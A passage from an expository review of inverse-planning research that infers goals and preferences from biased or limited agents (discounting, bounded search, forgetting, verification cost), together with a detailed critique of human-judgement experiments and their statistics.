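The tests used random 14-by-14 grids with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. The simulated demonstrators included an optimal agent, Naive and Sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, an agent that looked only a few steps ahead, and agents that were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each was simulated with and without softmax noise. Each method had 8,000 demonstrations. A method's score was the percentage of the maximum reward that an optimal planner would collect by relying on the inferred rewards.

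| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Network trained to copy an optimal agent | 67.0 |
| Network trained to copy a softmax agent | 79.7 |
| Planner learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5 |
| Planner learned by starting from an optimal agent | 86.4 |
| Planner and rewards learned together from scratch | 2.6 |
| Exact planner with no network, assuming near-optimal choice | 71.9 |

Learning the bias worked better than assuming the wrong bias, as long as the observer made one of the extra assumptions. Learning from scratch failed almost completely.

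Shah and colleagues were still discouraged, because the network planned imprecisely. With an optimal demonstrator, the exact planner scored 98.1%, while the network that had learned from known rewards scored 86.9%. Even without a model of discounting, the exact planner also did better with the noiseless Naive and Sophisticated discounters, scoring about 96% against 91% to 92%. Shah and colleagues concluded that learning the bias helped much less than using a network hurt. That conclusion depends on the demonstrator, though, since the exact planner's average across all demonstrators was well below that of either successful learning method.

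The score can also be high even if the observer has misjudged every square except the best one, because an optimal planner can do well by finding that square and staying there. All the demonstrators were simulated, so the study doesn't show how the methods would handle human biases.

Shah and colleagues called for a middle ground between flexible learning and known biases. Some later work still used plain softmax noise. *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023), for example, treats it as a standard choice that can account for unsystematic mistakes, but acknowledges that it leaves out the biases that Evans and Shah studied. Other researchers modeled a particular limit, such as a short search or a poor memory, and inferred how severe it was.

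### Planning a little and then acting

In the lunch model, the agent considers every possible route before taking a step. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an agent that plans part of the way, acts, and then plans again.

Each time it plans, the agent draws a random search budget, the number of states it will examine. It then runs a version of A\* search, a standard method that favours states for which the cost of getting there plus a rough guess at the remaining distance is low. The search is partly random, so the agent sometimes examines a less promising state. When the budget runs out, the agent follows its partial plan to the last state it selected. It plans again when it gets there or ends up somewhere unexpected.

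Two numbers, q and r, control the budget. After each state, the agent continues with probability q, and it stops searching once it has failed to continue r times. The main experiments used a q of 0.95 and an r of 2, which gives an average budget of 38 states. Lowering q to 0.8 would reduce the average to 8.

One of their test environments is a maze with locked doors, three coloured gems, and keys that each work only once. An agent may walk past a key, later discover that it needs the key, and go back. Or it may use its only key on a door that brings it closer to the blue gem, then find a second locked door in the way. It can no longer reach the gem, but the attempt clearly shows which gem it wanted.

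The observer can't list every partial plan, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use a *particle filter*. Each particle is one guess at the agent's goal and current plan. After each move the agent makes, the program gives more weight to the particles that predicted it and less to the others. The program extends a particle's plan only when the agent has moved past its end, which saves a lot of computation. If a few particles hold most of the weight, the program copies the heavily weighted ones and drops the rest.

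Suppose there are ten particles for each gem, and the agent turns left. Eight of the blue-gem plans, two of the yellow-gem plans and none of the red-gem plans had this as the next move. If the observer sees the move perfectly, the probabilities of the three goals are now 0.8, 0.2 and 0. One turn can be strong evidence because, in this model, the randomness is in the planning, and the agent carries out the plan it has made.

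A softmax model handles backtracking less well, because it gives a fairly high probability to an agent undoing its last few steps by mistake. In one maze, the agent picks up a key and later goes back for another, which it needs to reach the blue gem. The softmax model's inferred goal remained the yellow gem, while the particle filter's switched to the blue one.

The broader accuracy results are harder to interpret. Three quarters of the way through each walk in the gem maze, the particle filter ranked the right goal first 74% of the time. The ordinary softmax method did so 33% of the time, no better than guessing among three gems, mainly because its calculations hadn't settled after 250,000 steps. When Zhi-Xuan and colleagues made the job easier by showing it the walks in advance, it reached 80%. The particle filter's clearest advantage is therefore speed. It averaged 0.86 seconds per step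 in this maze, against 154 for the ordinary method.

Most of these walks came from simulated agents, and the imperfect ones came from the planner that the particle filter assumes. In a pilot, five people produced 30 walks each. The particle filter ranked their goal first 79% of the time in the gem maze and 73% of the time in a task where people stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues didn't test whether a hyperbolic discounter could explain the same walks.

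Going back for a key after walking past it is a good sign of limited search. A Naive discounter also abandons plans, but does so for a reward that is now close, like the doughnut at the second shop. A key gives no pleasure in itself, and an impatient agent who had planned the whole route would have picked it up the first time. A false belief could also explain the walk if the agent hadn't known the door was locked, so the observer needs to know what the agent could see.

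*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) changes how the agent searches. At each step, the agent searches a little more to improve its earlier estimates of each action's value. It then chooses by softmax, so it can make mistakes in both planning and acting. The observer can also propose new goals while watching, whereas the 2020 version needed a fixed list.

### Inferring how long the agent thought

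Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, treat how much the agent thinks as an unknown that the observer infers along with the agent's goals. In their introductory example, an agent is in a maze with a blue star and an orange star. It goes to the orange star when both are easy to find, but to the blue star when finding the way to the orange one takes a harder search, even though that path is no longer than before.

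A softmax model can't explain the change, because the values of the two stars have stayed the same. Discounting can't explain it either, because the delays are also the same. The agent must be reaching its search limit before it finds the orange star, and a hint about the first turn might be enough to help it.

The method works with *anytime algorithms*, which improve their answer step by step and can stop at any point. A search that looks 20 moves ahead has already worked out what an agent looking 1, 2 or 19 moves ahead would do. A single run therefore gives the observer the agent's probable choices under every budget up to 20. The probability of an action a, given rewards R, is an average over the possible budgets b:

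P(a | R) = Σ P(b) × P(a | R, b)

Suppose the budget is equally likely to be 5 or 20, and the agent takes the best option it has found with probability 0.9. Finding the orange star takes a budget of 12, and the agent goes to the blue one. An agent that prefers blue would do this with probability 0.9. An agent that prefers orange would do it with probability 0.1 if its budget were 20 and 0.9 if its budget were 5, which averages to 0.5. The choice therefore favours a preference for blue by only 1.8 to 1. The ratio would have been 9 to 1 if both stars had been easy to find.

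Jacob and colleagues tested the method on routes through mazes with five exits, each with its own reward. Five simulated agents looked 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 moves ahead. The method predicted 44% of their moves in new positions, compared with 20% for a softmax model and 16% for a model that assumed every agent looked 20 moves ahead. It also recovered the five budgets almost perfectly. The softmax model fitted nearly the same noise level to all five agents, so its noise parameter did not show that some planned much further ahead than others.

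Even under these ideal conditions, where the simulated agents worked exactly as the method assumed, more than half of the predictions were wrong. Jacob and colleagues suggest that the remaining errors come entirely from the estimated rewards, which is a concern for anyone using the method to learn preferences.

Their chess data came from real people. The players' goal was known, since they wanted to win, so the method had to infer only how much they searched. It used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. The inferred amount of search rose with the player's rating, the opponent's rating and the time allowed per move. One would expect this pattern, and it is encouraging that the method found it using only the moves.

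The method improved prediction only slightly. With separate search budgets for players of different strength, it predicted 44.17% of moves. The best earlier approach, which fits how widely players explore instead of how long they search, predicted 43.77%, and a model that copied human moves with no search predicted 42.06%. Jacob and colleagues also found little improvement in a game where one person describes a colour and another has to pick it out. But the method inferred that the weakest pairs of players described the colours literally, while stronger pairs sometimes considered how a listener would understand the words.

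Giving a player more time to think is another way to tell a small search budget from impatience. With more time, the player can search further and may find a better move. The extra time doesn't make the reward arrive sooner, so it shouldn't change the choice of someone who discounts future rewards and has already worked out the options, unless the wait also weakens a temptation.

### Forgetting what one has seen

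Carla updated her beliefs correctly and remembered everything she saw. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, AAAI 2026) models an agent that forgets. The agent makes the best choice it can given its beliefs, but it forms those beliefs from a damaged record of what it has observed.

The test is a T-shaped maze. The agent starts in a corridor, and a room at the bottom contains an object, such as a ball. There are two exits at the top, one marked with the same object. The agent earns a reward for reaching the matching exit, and more if it gets there quickly. It can see only the squares around it, so it has to look into the room and then remember the object on the way up.

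At every step, each remembered sighting of the object disappears with probability θ. The agent then uses Bayes' rule to work out its belief from whatever is left. Zhu and colleagues trained a separate policy for each value of θ, so the agents learned to allow for their own forgetfulness:

- With θ = 0, the agent looks once and goes straight to the right exit.
- With θ = 0.4, it looks at the object several times before leaving.
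- With θ = 0.7, it sets off, forgets, and goes back to check.
- With θ = 1, it doesn't look at all and picks an exit at random.

Looking several times makes sense because it leaves several memories. With θ = 0.4, the memory of a single sighting survives three steps with probability 0.6³, or 22%. If the agent has four memories of that age, at least one survives 62% of the time.

The observer knows the maze, the goal, what the agent has seen and how forgetting works, but not θ or what the agent remembers now. Zhu and colleagues infer both with a *nested particle filter*. Each outer particle is a possible value of θ with its own set of inner particles, which are possible contents of the agent's memory. At each step, the program lets every simulated memory decay at its own rate, computes the resulting belief, and calculates the probability of the agent's action under that belief. Inner particles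 gain weight if they made the action probable, and a value of θ gains weight if its inner particles did so on average.

Suppose the agent reaches the top of the corridor and turns back. With θ = 0.7, say 7 of the 10 simulated memories no longer include the object. An agent that has forgotten the object turns back with probability 0.8, and one that remembers it does so with probability 0.02. The average over the 10 memories is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.566. With θ = 0, every simulated memory is intact, so the probability is 0.02. The turn is about 28 times as probable with θ = 0.7 as with θ = 0. If θ is 0.7, the turn also raises the probability that the agent has forgotten the object from 70% to 99%.

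Zhu and colleagues ran this method on simulated agents with 11 values of θ, from 0 to 1. The average error in the estimate of θ fell by 90% within 45 steps and by 95% within 78. After 100 steps, it was less than 0.01. In one run with a true value of 0.4, the method took a while to distinguish 0.4 from 0.6, because agents with similar memories often act alike.

In another simulation, an assistant used these estimates to decide how to help. It mostly did not help agents with good memories, and it gave reminders to those with moderate memory loss. Agents with θ of 0.9 or more would have forgotten a reminder immediately, so the assistant more often told them what to do.

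All of these results come from simulations in which the observer already knew what the agent wanted, so they don't show whether an observer could infer preferences and memory limits together, as Evans and colleagues do for preferences and discounting. Zhu and colleagues also say their model of forgetting is probably too simple for realistic agents.

Going back to check something one has already seen is hard to explain by impatience, because it delays the reward and gives no pleasure of its own. The agent with no memory is harder to identify. If looking into the room takes two extra steps, an exponential discounter with δ below 0.71 would also skip looking, since a 50% chance of the reward now would be worth more than a certain reward two steps later. An observer could distinguish the two agents by telling the agent at the start which object is in the room. The impatient agent would go to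 the correct exit, while the agent with no memory would still have to guess.

### Rejecting what is hard to check

Someone may also turn down a good option because judging it would take too much effort. *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2026) studies an assistant that suggests changes to a piece of work, such as a computer program, for the user to accept or reject. A large rewrite might improve the program a great deal, but the user would have to read all of it to be sure.

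In their model, the probability of acceptance depends on the value the user would gain, ΔV, minus a cost that grows with the size of the change, d. In one of their examples, the gain is equal to d and the cost is 0.5d², so

P(accept) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d − 0.5d²)))

The user accepts a change of size 1 with probability 0.62, size 2 with probability 0.5, and size 3 with probability 0.18. The larger changes are worth more to the user, but an observer who ignored the effort of checking would conclude that the user disliked them.

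An assistant that suggested only what the user would probably accept would also learn slowly about how much the effort of checking matters to the user. Zhu and colleagues use Fisher information, a standard measure, to calculate how much a single answer reveals about this. In the same example, it is about three times as high for a change of size 3 as for a change of size 2. Checking a very small change takes almost no effort, and the user is almost certain to refuse an enormous one, so the assistant learns little from the answer in either case. The most informative suggestion is between these extremes, and they prove that, under mild conditions, the user is always more likely to reject it than accept it. They tested an assistant that plans this way, but only with simulated users.

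## Asking people to explain the same choices

Most tests of these richer models used simulated agents, for which the researchers had chosen the right answers. Evans and colleagues had no right answers for the walks to lunch in their study, so they compared their model's answers with those of human judges. According to Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, they recruited the judges through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay.

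The three experiments had 241 subjects in total, if nobody took part twice. In each experiment, subjects had a different amount of background information and a different way to answer.

### Four explanations to rate

In the first experiment, 120 subjects were divided into two groups. One group saw Alice's walk, which ends at the second doughnut shop, and the other saw Beth's, which takes the long route to the café. Subjects knew that the walker had accurate knowledge of the restaurants. They had also seen her take an efficient route to the café for two earlier lunches. They then rated four explanations from 1 to 3.

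The explanations for Alice's walk were that she gave in to the temptation of a doughnut, wanted variety, preferred doughnuts, or found the café too far away. The explanations for Beth's were that she was avoiding temptation, wanted variety, liked a long walk, or wanted to try the noodle shop. Giving in to temptation had the highest average rating for Alice, and avoiding temptation had the highest for Beth.

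The background information made false beliefs and a simple preference for doughnuts poor explanations, so the experiment mainly shows that people accept temptation as an explanation when the main alternatives are weak. Evans and colleagues chose the four explanations they offered from among the most common ones that people wrote themselves in an earlier pilot. This makes it less likely that subjects thought of temptation only because it was on the list.

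The names of the restaurants are a bigger problem. People already think of doughnuts as tempting and vegetarian food as good for you, so a subject could have picked temptation without looking at the route. The model has no information about food and has to infer temptation from the path. Swapping the signs would be a good control. The walker would then head for a doughnut shop and stop at a vegetarian café on the way, and subjects who still said "temptation" would have to be inferring it from the path.

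The earlier lunches may also affect how people explain the choice. A doughnut looks like a lapse after two efficient trips to the café, but after two doughnut lunches the same walk might look like a roundabout way of getting a third. Showing different earlier lunches to different subjects would reveal how much this history affects their explanations.

Evans and colleagues report no model predictions for these ratings, and their model doesn't include a preference for variety. The first experiment therefore supports including temptation in the model, but doesn't test the model's numerical predictions.

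### Explanations in people's own words

In the second experiment, subjects saw no earlier lunches and were not told that the walker was well informed. The two doughnut shops could now differ in quality, and the noodle shop on Beth's route was closed. Thirty-one subjects explained Alice's walk in their own words, and 40 explained Beth's.

The researchers sorted the explanations into temptation, false belief, preference and "other", and matched the first three to properties of the agents in their model:

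| Explanation | Property of the agent |
|---|---|
| Didn't know the first doughnut shop was open | Gives it a probability below 0.15 of being open |
| Wrongly thought the noodle shop was open | Gives it a probability above 0.85 of being open |
| Liked the second doughnut shop better | Higher utility for the second shop than the first |
| Gave in to temptation, or avoided it | Naive, or Sophisticated |

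One subject wrote that the walker "did not know there was a closer location", which attributes the choice to a false belief. Another wrote that "the temptation was too much to fight".

For each property, Evans and colleagues computed the *marginal likelihood* of the walk, which is the walk's average probability over all the agents with that property. They then rescaled these likelihoods to add up to 1 and compared them with the share of subjects who gave each explanation. False beliefs and preferences ranked above temptation in both the model's results and the subjects' explanations.

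In the model, this happens because temptation produces these walks only within a narrow range of utilities. A simplified version of Alice's walk shows the size of the effect. Suppose a doughnut gives a utility of x on arrival and the café gives y one step after arrival, with x and y equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Walking reduces utility very little, there is almost no noise, and the distances are the same as before.

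A Naive walker with k = 1 sets out for the café if y/7 is more than x/3, and gives in at the second doughnut shop if x is more than y/4. Both conditions hold only when y is between 2.33x and 4x, which is true of 9% of the possible pairs. A walker who doesn't discount and thinks the first shop is closed will go to the second whenever x is more than y, which happens 50% of the time. A walker who knows about both shops but likes the second one better will go there unless they like the café even more, which gives 67% when all three utilities are drawn from the same range. The walk is therefore five to eight times as probable under the other two explanations as under temptation.

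The same calculation fits the first experiment. Once the earlier lunches have shown that y is more than x, and the walker is well informed and finds the doughnut shops equally good, the other two explanations can't produce the walk without noise. Temptation now produces it for 18% of the remaining pairs. Temptation should therefore do well as an explanation in the first experiment and badly in the second, and it did. This is the paper's most impressive match between the calculation and people's answers, but the two experiments also differed in how subjects answered. Perhaps people seldom think of temptation by themselves but find it a good explanation when someone suggests it. Testing this would require using both kinds of answer with both kinds of background.

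It's also unclear whether people's ranking of the explanations had the same basis as the model's. A marginal likelihood leaves out how common each kind of agent is. Someone who thinks that people often overlook shops has a good reason to write down a false belief, regardless of the range of utilities over which temptation would explain the choice. In the simplified example, temptation would be as strong an explanation as false belief if Naive walkers were about six times as common as walkers who don't know about the first shop. The properties can also overlap, since a walker can be both Naive and misinformed, so the rescaled numbers are not probabilities of competing explanations.

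Evans and colleagues report that the model and the subjects agreed on the three highest-scoring categories. But there were only four categories, and the last was "other", which matches no property in the table and attracted few explanations, so it would have been hard for the model and the subjects to disagree about the top three.

The order within the top three is more informative, but there were too few subjects to establish it. If 30% of subjects gave some explanation, the 95% interval would be about ±16 percentage points with 31 people and ±14 with 40. Sorting the explanations adds uncertainty too, because one that says the walker smelled the doughnuts and changed his mind could count as temptation or preference. Evans and colleagues don't say whether a second person sorted the explanations independently. Two people who don't know the model's predictions should each sort them, and the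 researchers should report how often the two agree.

### Twenty-seven people out of fifty

In the third experiment, 50 subjects saw the three lunches, two of doughnuts and one at the café, and judged whether the walker preferred doughnuts or the café. Evans and colleagues report that 54% chose the café, with a 95% interval of ±7 points, and compare this with the model's probability of 0.59.

The interval looks too narrow. If each subject gave one answer, 27 people chose the café and 23 chose doughnuts. The standard error of that share is

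√(0.54 × 0.46 / 50) = 0.07

A 95% interval extends about two standard errors each way, so it should be about ±14 points here, or from 40% to 68%. An interval of ±7 points would require about 195 people. The interval could be narrower if the subjects gave more than one answer or a graded one, but the paper doesn't mention this. Even the published interval, 47% to 61%, includes an even split. Fifty tosses of a fair coin give at least 27 heads about a third of the time.

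The result is still good evidence against the simple theory that people think you prefer whatever you choose most often. If everyone had just counted meals, almost nobody would have chosen the café. Evans and colleagues rightly say they found little support for this theory.

They also suggest that subjects worked out the preference by recognising that the walker was planning around temptation. The evidence for this is much weaker. Subjects who misunderstood the task and guessed would also have split about evenly. Others may have thought that a longer walk shows a stronger preference. If the two doughnut lunches took three steps each and the café lunch took seven, adding up the steps would favour the café by 7 to 6 without any discounting.

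Evans and colleagues rely on the first two experiments for this step, because subjects there explained the same long walk to the café as a way of avoiding temptation. But those were different people, and that explanation ranked first only when subjects had seen two earlier café lunches. In the second experiment, it ranked below false belief and preference. It would have been better to ask the 50 subjects to explain the long walk as well, so that the researchers could check whether those who mentioned temptation were also the ones who chose the café.

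The experiment also can't do much to separate the model from its main rival, the version without time inconsistency. That version infers a preference for doughnuts, but Evans and colleagues don't report how strong it is. If the rival gave the café a probability of 0.45, for example, both models' predictions would fall inside the wider interval.

### Can a share of people match a probability?

Even if a much larger experiment had found that exactly 59% of people chose the café, it isn't obvious that this would count as agreement with the model. The model's 0.59 is how confident one observer should be, while 59% is the share of observers who gave that answer.

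Eberhardt and Danks, in *Confirmation in the Cognitive Sciences*, object to this kind of comparison. In their example, a model gives three hypotheses probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Anyone who holds those beliefs and wants to be right should choose the third, so everyone should choose it. Yet researchers commonly count the model as successful if 30%, 30% and 40% of people choose the three hypotheses. Eberhardt and Danks list four claims that can't all be true:

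- People update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.
- They choose the answer with the highest expected utility.
- The experiment gives everyone the same prior beliefs and the same reasons to answer correctly.
- The shares of people giving each answer match the model's posterior.

By this reasoning, if all 50 subjects had reached the model's 0.59, all 50 should have said that the walker prefers the café.

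One reply is to give up the second claim. *One and Done?* (Vul, Goodman and colleagues, 2014) proposes that people think of one or a few possible explanations at random, with more probable ones coming to mind more often, and answer on that basis. If each subject thought of one explanation, 59% would choose the café. Vul and colleagues argue that this can be sensible, because considering more explanations takes time that people could spend on other decisions. If the model's probabilities are correct, someone who always gives the more likely answer will be right 59% of the time, compared with 52% for someone who thinks of a single explanation.

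But the share of people expected to choose the café depends on how many explanations each person considers. If people think of three and go with the majority, 63% should choose the café. This should rise to 67% with five explanations and 97% with 101. Evans and colleagues didn't measure how many explanations people consider, so their model doesn't predict any particular share.

Vul and colleagues support their proposal with data from more than 100 people who learned to sort objects into two categories and then sorted seven test objects. For each object, the share of people who chose a category almost exactly matched the probability from a Bayesian model. But each person's seven answers looked as if that person had settled on one or a few sorting rules. The researchers could see this only because each person answered several questions, whereas each subject in the third lunch experiment seems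 to have answered only one.

Murray, Patel and Yee (2015), in *Posterior Probability Matching and Human Perceptual Decision Making*, found evidence on the other side. When people went through each block of trials in perceptual tasks twice, practised observers repeated their answers more consistently than they would have if they had chosen at random in proportion to the posterior. In the lunch example, someone who thought of a new explanation each time would give the same answer twice only 52% of the time. A researcher could test whether people do this by showing them the same lunches again later, with the maps flipped so that they are harder to recognise.

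Or the subjects may have started with different beliefs, contrary to the third claim. Suppose half of them think people rarely walk the wrong way by mistake, and are 70% sure that the walker prefers the café. The rest think such mistakes are common, and are 48% sure. Their average confidence is 59%, but if everyone gives the likelier answer, only half will answer that the walker prefers the café.

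Researchers can ask each person for a probability. *A Bayesian perspective on observers’ inference of group norms* describes an experiment that compared people's answers with a model's posterior, using a regression that allowed for differences between participants. The slope was 0.69, with a 95% interval from 0.29 to 1.15. A positive slope means that people tended to give higher probabilities when the model's posterior was higher, but they could still have been too confident or too cautious overall. Checking whether the numbers match also requires comparing their levels.

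### Building a better comparison

A match between a model's answers and people's answers is stronger evidence for the model if simpler models fail to match them. Bergen, Evans and Tenenbaum show why this is worth checking in *Learning Structured Preferences*. They gave 480 people on Mechanical Turk stories about someone choosing between bundles of goods. In one story, John picks a holiday with three beach days and four cruise days over one with four beach days and two cruise days. The next year, he has to choose between a holiday with five days of each and one with eight beach days and two cruise days.

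The researchers predicted people's answers with utility functions from economics and with rules of thumb that don't use utility. One rule was to work out which good the person prefers and take the bundle with the most of it. Another was to take the bundle whose proportions were closest to those of the earlier choice. In the four stories where one good could replace the other, predictions from the matching utility function correlated with people's answers at 0.83 to 0.95, and predictions from the first rule at 0.76 to 0.96. In the four where the goods had to go together, like bicycle wheels and frames, the correlations were 0.69 to 0.87 for the matching utility function and 0.70 to 0.94 for the second rule.

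High correlations therefore gave little reason to prefer the utility models, but these models better captured how strongly people favoured one bundle over the other. For the lunch choices, the alternatives should at least include counting meals and adding up steps, as well as the model without time inconsistency.

Bergen and colleagues also found in pre-testing that people were guessing the price of a bundle from its size. They then told subjects that the bundles cost the same, and dropped a story in which equal prices made no sense. In a pre-test of the lunch maps, researchers could ask people what they assume about the food, the prices and the walker's hunger.

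#### Choosing what to show

Two walks and one set of three lunches are few cases for testing a model with five unknown traits. In *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017) had people rank 47 choices by how strongly each suggested a preference for an item, X. A wrong model is much less likely to reproduce a ranking of 47 choices than to pick the top three categories out of four.

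Many of the choices also distinguish between rival theories. Suppose someone takes a bag containing candy X and three other candies, leaving a bag with only one. Someone who loves X would do this, so the choice should be strong evidence under a theory based only on how well it fits a love of X. But nearly everyone would take the bigger bag, so a Bayesian observer learns little from the choice. When people ranked the choices by how strongly they suggested a preference for X, this one came fourteenth from the bottom. The top-ranked choice was taking X alone and leaving a bag with four other candies.

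A computer can help to find such cases. *Practical optimal experiment design with probabilistic programs* (Ouyang, Tessler and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that calculates how much each possible experiment can be expected to change a researcher's beliefs about rival models. The paper's simplest example compares two theories of how people predict the next flip of a coin. One is that people always assume the coin is fair, and the other is that they learn its bias from the flips they see. Showing people two heads followed by two tails wouldn't distinguish the theories, because both predict that half of people will expect heads next. After four heads, the first theory still predicts half, but the second predicts five sixths.

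The same reasoning applies to the lunches. If one model predicts that 59% of people will choose the café and another predicts 45%, a single answer of "café" favours the first by only 1.3 to 1. On a map where the models predict 90% and 20%, the same answer would favour the first by 4.5 to 1. One promising change is to switch the positions of the two doughnut shops and ask subjects where the walker will eat next time. Subjects who think the walker gave in to temptation should expect a stop at whichever shop is beside the road to the café. Those who think the walker liked the second shop better should expect a trip to that shop wherever it is. Asking for predictions also avoids having to sort written explanations.

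Ouyang and colleagues show that the best experiment isn't always one where two theories give opposite answers, as they do here, though researchers often look for such cases. They examined a classic experiment on how people learn categories, which Medin and Schaffer had designed around one object that two theories would put in different categories. The theories disagreed only slightly about that object, and the other objects did little to distinguish them. The best of 933 possible designs was expected to be about 2.5 times as informative as Medin and Schaffer's with a single participant.

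The best design can also change with the number of participants. If all the models might be wrong, Ouyang and colleagues suggest choosing the experiment by treating every possible result as equally likely, instead of relying on the models' predictions. The probability of each answer may be too hard to calculate for models with limited search or memory. *Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design for Simulator Models of Cognition* (Valentin, Kleinegesse and colleagues, 2021) presents a method that needs only simulations from the models, and tests it in simulations of gambling-style tasks.

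#### How many people, and how many answers

A researcher would need about 240 subjects for an 80% chance of ruling out an even split if 59% of people really would choose the café, and about 1,200 if 54% would. Improving the maps would cost less than recruiting more people.

Another option is to ask each person more questions. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) describes an experiment that also used data from 50 people, but each of them judged 40 to 50 pairs of short clips from a delivery game, and the final dataset had 1,812 preferences. One person's answers tend to be alike, so these preferences give less information than answers from 1,812 different people would, but they show how each person's judgements change from case to case.

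Subjects in that experiment could also answer "same" or "can't tell", so they didn't have to guess. The researchers tested whether subjects understood the task and removed the data of those who scored poorly. In the third lunch experiment, these steps would have helped to separate undecided people from confused ones.

Researchers should also settle the model's priors, the categories and the rules for excluding people before they see the answers. Marcus and Davis (2013), in *How Robust Are Probabilistic Models of Higher-Level Cognition?*, criticise Bayesian work on the mind for choosing tasks and models in ways that make the fit look better than it is. Here, the model's 0.59 rises when the prior gives less weight to very noisy walkers, so researchers who were free to adjust that prior after the experiment could move the prediction closer to people's answers.

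#### Asking about one thing at a time

Free answers show which explanations people think of, and fixed answers are easier to compare with a model. A researcher can have both by asking for a free explanation first and only then showing the fixed questions. Those questions should ask separately about what the walker knew, planned and preferred, because a single explanation mixes them together. For Alice's walk, the answers should differ like this:

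| Explanation | Did the walker know the first doughnut shop was open? | Where did the walker plan to eat? | Which meal does the walker prefer overall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temptation | Yes | The café | The café's |
| False belief | No | The second doughnut shop | A doughnut |
| Likes the second shop better | Yes | The second doughnut shop | A doughnut from that shop |

The question about the plan tests self-control, because only the tempted walker ends up somewhere other than planned. If subjects give a probability for each answer, they can also say they are unsure what the walker knew but fairly confident about what the walker preferred, or that the walker was both misinformed and tempted.

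The wording of the last question matters a lot because "prefers" could mean enjoying the food more, wanting it more at the time, or thinking it the better choice. The model instead compares total utility before discounting. A subject might believe that the walker loves doughnuts, knows the café is the better choice and often gives in. That subject could reasonably say the walker prefers either one, so some of the 23 people who apparently chose doughnuts may have agreed with the model's account of the walker.

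## How people read false beliefs and mistakes

The lunch experiments tested a model on two walks and one set of three lunches. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017) used 73 walks and asked people to judge together what the walker wanted and what the walker believed.

A hungry student leaves an office on a campus with two parking spots for food trucks. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican trucks sometimes come. The Korean truck is in the near spot, in plain view, but a building hides the far spot. The student walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean one.

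People who watched this walk judged that the student liked Mexican food best, then Korean, then Lebanese, and had set out believing the Mexican truck was in the far spot. The Mexican truck never appears on the screen, so an onlooker can't identify the student's favourite from where the student ends up.

The model's agent plans much like Carla, who walked to a closed noodle shop. Each step slightly reduces its total utility, and it learns from whatever is in its line of sight. The observer infers the agent's utilities and initial beliefs together.

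Sixteen people from a university subject pool rated how much the student liked each truck and how strongly the student had believed that each truck, or nothing, was in the far spot. Baker and colleagues compared the average ratings with their full model and three simpler ones. They fitted each model to some of the scenarios and tested it on the rest, using many random splits. The correlations were:

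| Model | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| The student always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Weighted cues from the student's movements | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The second and third models show that inferences about beliefs and desires depend on each other. A model that leaves out false beliefs can't predict belief ratings, and it also predicts desires less well. A model that leaves out the effort of walking loses most of its ability to predict belief ratings, because a detour is evidence of what the student expected only if the student would rather not walk further.

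The last row is a problem for inverse planning because a formula that doesn't represent mental states matched the belief ratings as well as the full model did. The formula adds up how far the student moved towards each spot. It had ten fitted weights, and its predictions fell into two clusters with little variation within each, so it captured only the broad pattern of the ratings.

### Why beliefs were harder to match

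The 73 walks belong to seven types, which differ in whether there are one or two trucks and in whether the student goes straight to the near truck, stops on seeing the far spot, turns back or carries on. Desire ratings depended almost entirely on the type. Belief ratings also varied with small changes in the campus layout between walks of the same type. The model's predictions showed the same contrast. Within a type, they varied about three times as much for beliefs as for desires.

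Some illustrative numbers suggest why. Say the student values Mexican food at 20, Korean at 10 and Lebanese at 5. Going to the far spot costs 2 more than stopping at the Korean truck, and going there and back costs 4 more. If p is the student's confidence that the Mexican truck is there, the detour is worth making when

p × 18 + (1 − p) × 6 > 10

so p must be above one third. If the building were twice as long and both costs doubled, p would have to be above 0.57. Either way the student passes the Korean truck and then returns to it, so the ranking of the three trucks looks the same. The length of the detour mainly changes how confident the student must have been.

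Once Baker and colleagues took account of the type of walk, the model's predictions for individual walks had almost no remaining correlation with desire ratings (0.07). The overall correlation of 0.91 for desires therefore comes from getting about seven patterns right. For beliefs, the overall correlation was lower (0.78), but the test was harder, and the remaining correlation of 0.28 is modest but shows that the model captured some of the finer variation.

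A second experiment gives stronger evidence against the movement formula. This time 176 people saw only the agent's path and had to work out where three food carts were. They knew that the agent preferred cart A to B and B to C, and that A and B might be closed. In one path, the agent looks at the north cart, walks west until it can see the cart there, then returns to the north cart.

The agent left the north cart at first, so that cart wasn't an open A. It wasn't C either, or the agent would have gone on to check the east for something better. So B is in the north. The agent also stopped searching after looking west, so A must be there and closed. People overwhelmingly reached this answer, and so did the model. Across 19 paths, the full model correlated with people's ratings at 0.91. The movement formula correlated at 0.61, although it now had 48 fitted weights.

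### Onlookers who forget what the walker doesn't know

In the food-truck task, the screen showed what the student could see, and participants had to rate every possible belief. Both features may have prompted participants to think about beliefs. In *Egocentric Tendencies in Theory of Mind Reasoning*, Pöppel and Kopp (2019) removed most of this help.

People watched four recordings of real players in mazes with four exits, each leading to a different colour. In two recordings, the player knew from the start which exit led to which colour. In the other two, the player had to get close enough to see. The viewers could always see all the colours. At 22 pauses, they chose the colour they thought the player wanted or answered "I do not know".

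Most of the 110 people in the first group chose the nearest exit, even after the player had turned away from two exits, which showed that the player was still searching. For the two searching players, people's choices correlated at 0.95 and 0.85 with a model that assumed the player knew everything, but at 0.30 and 0.62 with a model that tracked what the player didn't know.

A second group of 57 people first had to say whether the player knew which exit was which. They answered "I do not know" about the player's goal 14.9% of the time, compared with 4.7% in the first group. But at each pause, at most 55% said the player lacked this knowledge, and many who said so then ignored it when naming the goal.

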